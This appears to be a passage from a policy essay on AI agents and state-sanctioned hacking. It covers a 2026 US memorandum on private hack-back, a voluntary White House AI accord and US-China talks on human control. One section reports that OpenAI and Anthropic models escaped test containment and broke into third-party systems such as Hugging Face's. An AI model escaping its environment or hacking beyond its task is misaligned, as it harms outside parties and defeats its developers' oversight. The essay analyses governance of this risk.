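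On 12 August President Trump signed a memorandum that lets private companies hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. Under the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), vetted companies can spy on, disrupt or destroy these groups' networks. Two officials, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review every operation and approve it in writing. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. If an operation strays, for example into a computer in the United States, the company must stop and report it. The departments can require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company loses if it breaks its contract.

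Under the memorandum, officials must also assume that a foreign group is not part of a foreign government unless they have clear intelligence that it is. This makes it easier to act against criminals who hide their connections, but also to attack a state's hackers by mistake.

The memorandum's public text doesn't mention AI, though there is also a classified annex. Just Security notes that nothing in the public text excludes AI agents. Officials must approve each operation beforehand, so a company can't have an agent seek out criminals at will. But officials could approve a plan that an agent then carries out alone, much as a commander can under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The article recommends realistic testing, constant monitoring, a way to shut the agent down, a narrower list of targets and stronger penalties. Stronger penalties are sensible because losing $1 million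 would matter little to a large AI company.

Roberto Baldoni, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, approves of the memorandum's arrangement, in which companies carry out operations and the government keeps authority over them. In *Fighting AI with AI* (2026), he suggests that companies should be free to take narrow, reversible measures on systems they control, such as cutting off an agent's access, but that only a government should authorise entry into an adversary's or another country's network. This limit is easier to apply because it does not depend on how autonomous the agent is, but it would not restrict how many attacks governments could authorise.

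### Hacking that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including a prototype for internal use only. The models escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face and other third parties. OpenAI had taken steps to prevent this. The models were pursuing the narrow task they had been given in the test. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported that Anthropic's models had also escaped internal testing and hacked companies.

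Restricting a model's release does not prevent this kind of accident, because the developer itself is running the model. A developer has to test a model to find out whether it has crossed a capability threshold, and testing a model that is good at hacking is dangerous. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards against severe harm before a High model was released, but required them during development only for a Critical model. OpenAI did not declare a model Critical until September, two months after the attack. A conditional limit can therefore take effect too late if developers can discover the danger only by running the system. California's lawsuit concerns OpenAI's public statements about how it handled this risk.

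The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) addresses the problem more directly. Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models during both training and deployment, and to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Each company will have an internal team to check these controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee the work.

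The Accord covers training, which closes part of the gap that the July attack exposed, at least on paper. But it is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a common auditor or specify how to test a model. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing". The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to write these steps into law.

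The word "unintended" greatly narrows the promise. If an intelligence officer tells a model to break into a foreign network, the hacking is intended, and the Accord does not rule it out. A criminal who tricks a model into an attack is a harder case, because the criminal intends the attack but the developer does not. The phrase "sole object" in the 1899 gas declaration had a similar weakness. The Accord is also easy for developers to support, because no company wants its models to attack strangers by accident. Signing mostly commits a developer to pay for monitoring and audits that it already had good reason to want.

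Together, the Accord and the August memorandum suggest that the American government objects to hacking that nobody ordered, not to autonomous hacking itself. An AI agent that attacks a criminal group's servers under an approved plan would be consistent with both documents.

### Could the United States and China agree on a limit?

Think tank researchers writing in Just Security believe a complete ban on highly autonomous hacking agents is unlikely to succeed, because the agents would be too valuable to states. They recommend that states promise not to use them against nuclear command systems. They also recommend that states confirm that existing norms against attacks on critical infrastructure and civilian targets apply to these agents, which the UN norms of 2015 do not mention. In the United States, they say, senior officials should have to authorise high-risk operations.

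In a bilateral version, the United States and China might promise never to let AI agents attack each other's power grids, water systems or hospitals without a person in control. Each government has a selfish reason to want this, since an agent could spread beyond its target or the other side could mistake it for the start of a war. According to the same researchers, cyber operations have rarely led to serious escalation partly because people could pause or abort them. Like the ban on blinding lasers, the promise would exclude a use that armed forces can mostly do without, because a government would give up little by keeping someone in charge of an attack that might start a war.

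A ban on autonomy would also be very hard to verify. The victim of an attack sees the damage but usually can't tell whether a person or an agent chose each step. Anthropic could estimate how much of the 2025 operation Claude had done because the attackers were using Anthropic's own service. A state that runs a model on its own computers keeps the records itself, and China would have little reason to trust what American companies found in their own records. A government could also comply by having an officer approve every step without reading it. In the repeated game described earlier, sustaining restraint required much more patience when the other side noticed only one breach in ten, and breaches of this ban would probably be noticed about as rarely.

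One way around this is to ban attacks on infrastructure whether or not an AI carries them out. People notice when the electricity goes off, although they may still argue about who did it. But this ban would demand much more of both governments, and watching for outages would not reveal hackers who had gained access and were waiting. If the ban also covered such preparations, each side would have to search its own networks for well-hidden intruders. Otherwise, each could keep its access and promise not to use it, but would still be tempted to do so on the first day of a war.

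A channel for reporting incidents needs less trust than a ban. If an American AI agent escaped and damaged a Chinese hospital's network, Washington could tell Beijing what had happened before anyone retaliated. But a government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, so a warning would be most credible if it came before the damage was obvious and helped the victim stop the agent.

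In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up such a channel and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI". In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

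Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent telling CNBC the next day that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Trump said he and Xi would create some joint safety mechanisms, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. On the day of the meeting, Trump also said he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

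Bessent's version goes further than the promise Biden and Xi made in 2024, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But in the same interview he first said it covered "any military decisions" and then only "major" operations. The narrower version may not cover most hacking, because spies and police carry out many cyber operations and governments usually keep the others below the level of open conflict. An agent that quietly enters a power company's network and waits there might not count as a major military operation until a person, or the agent itself, decides to turn off the power. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
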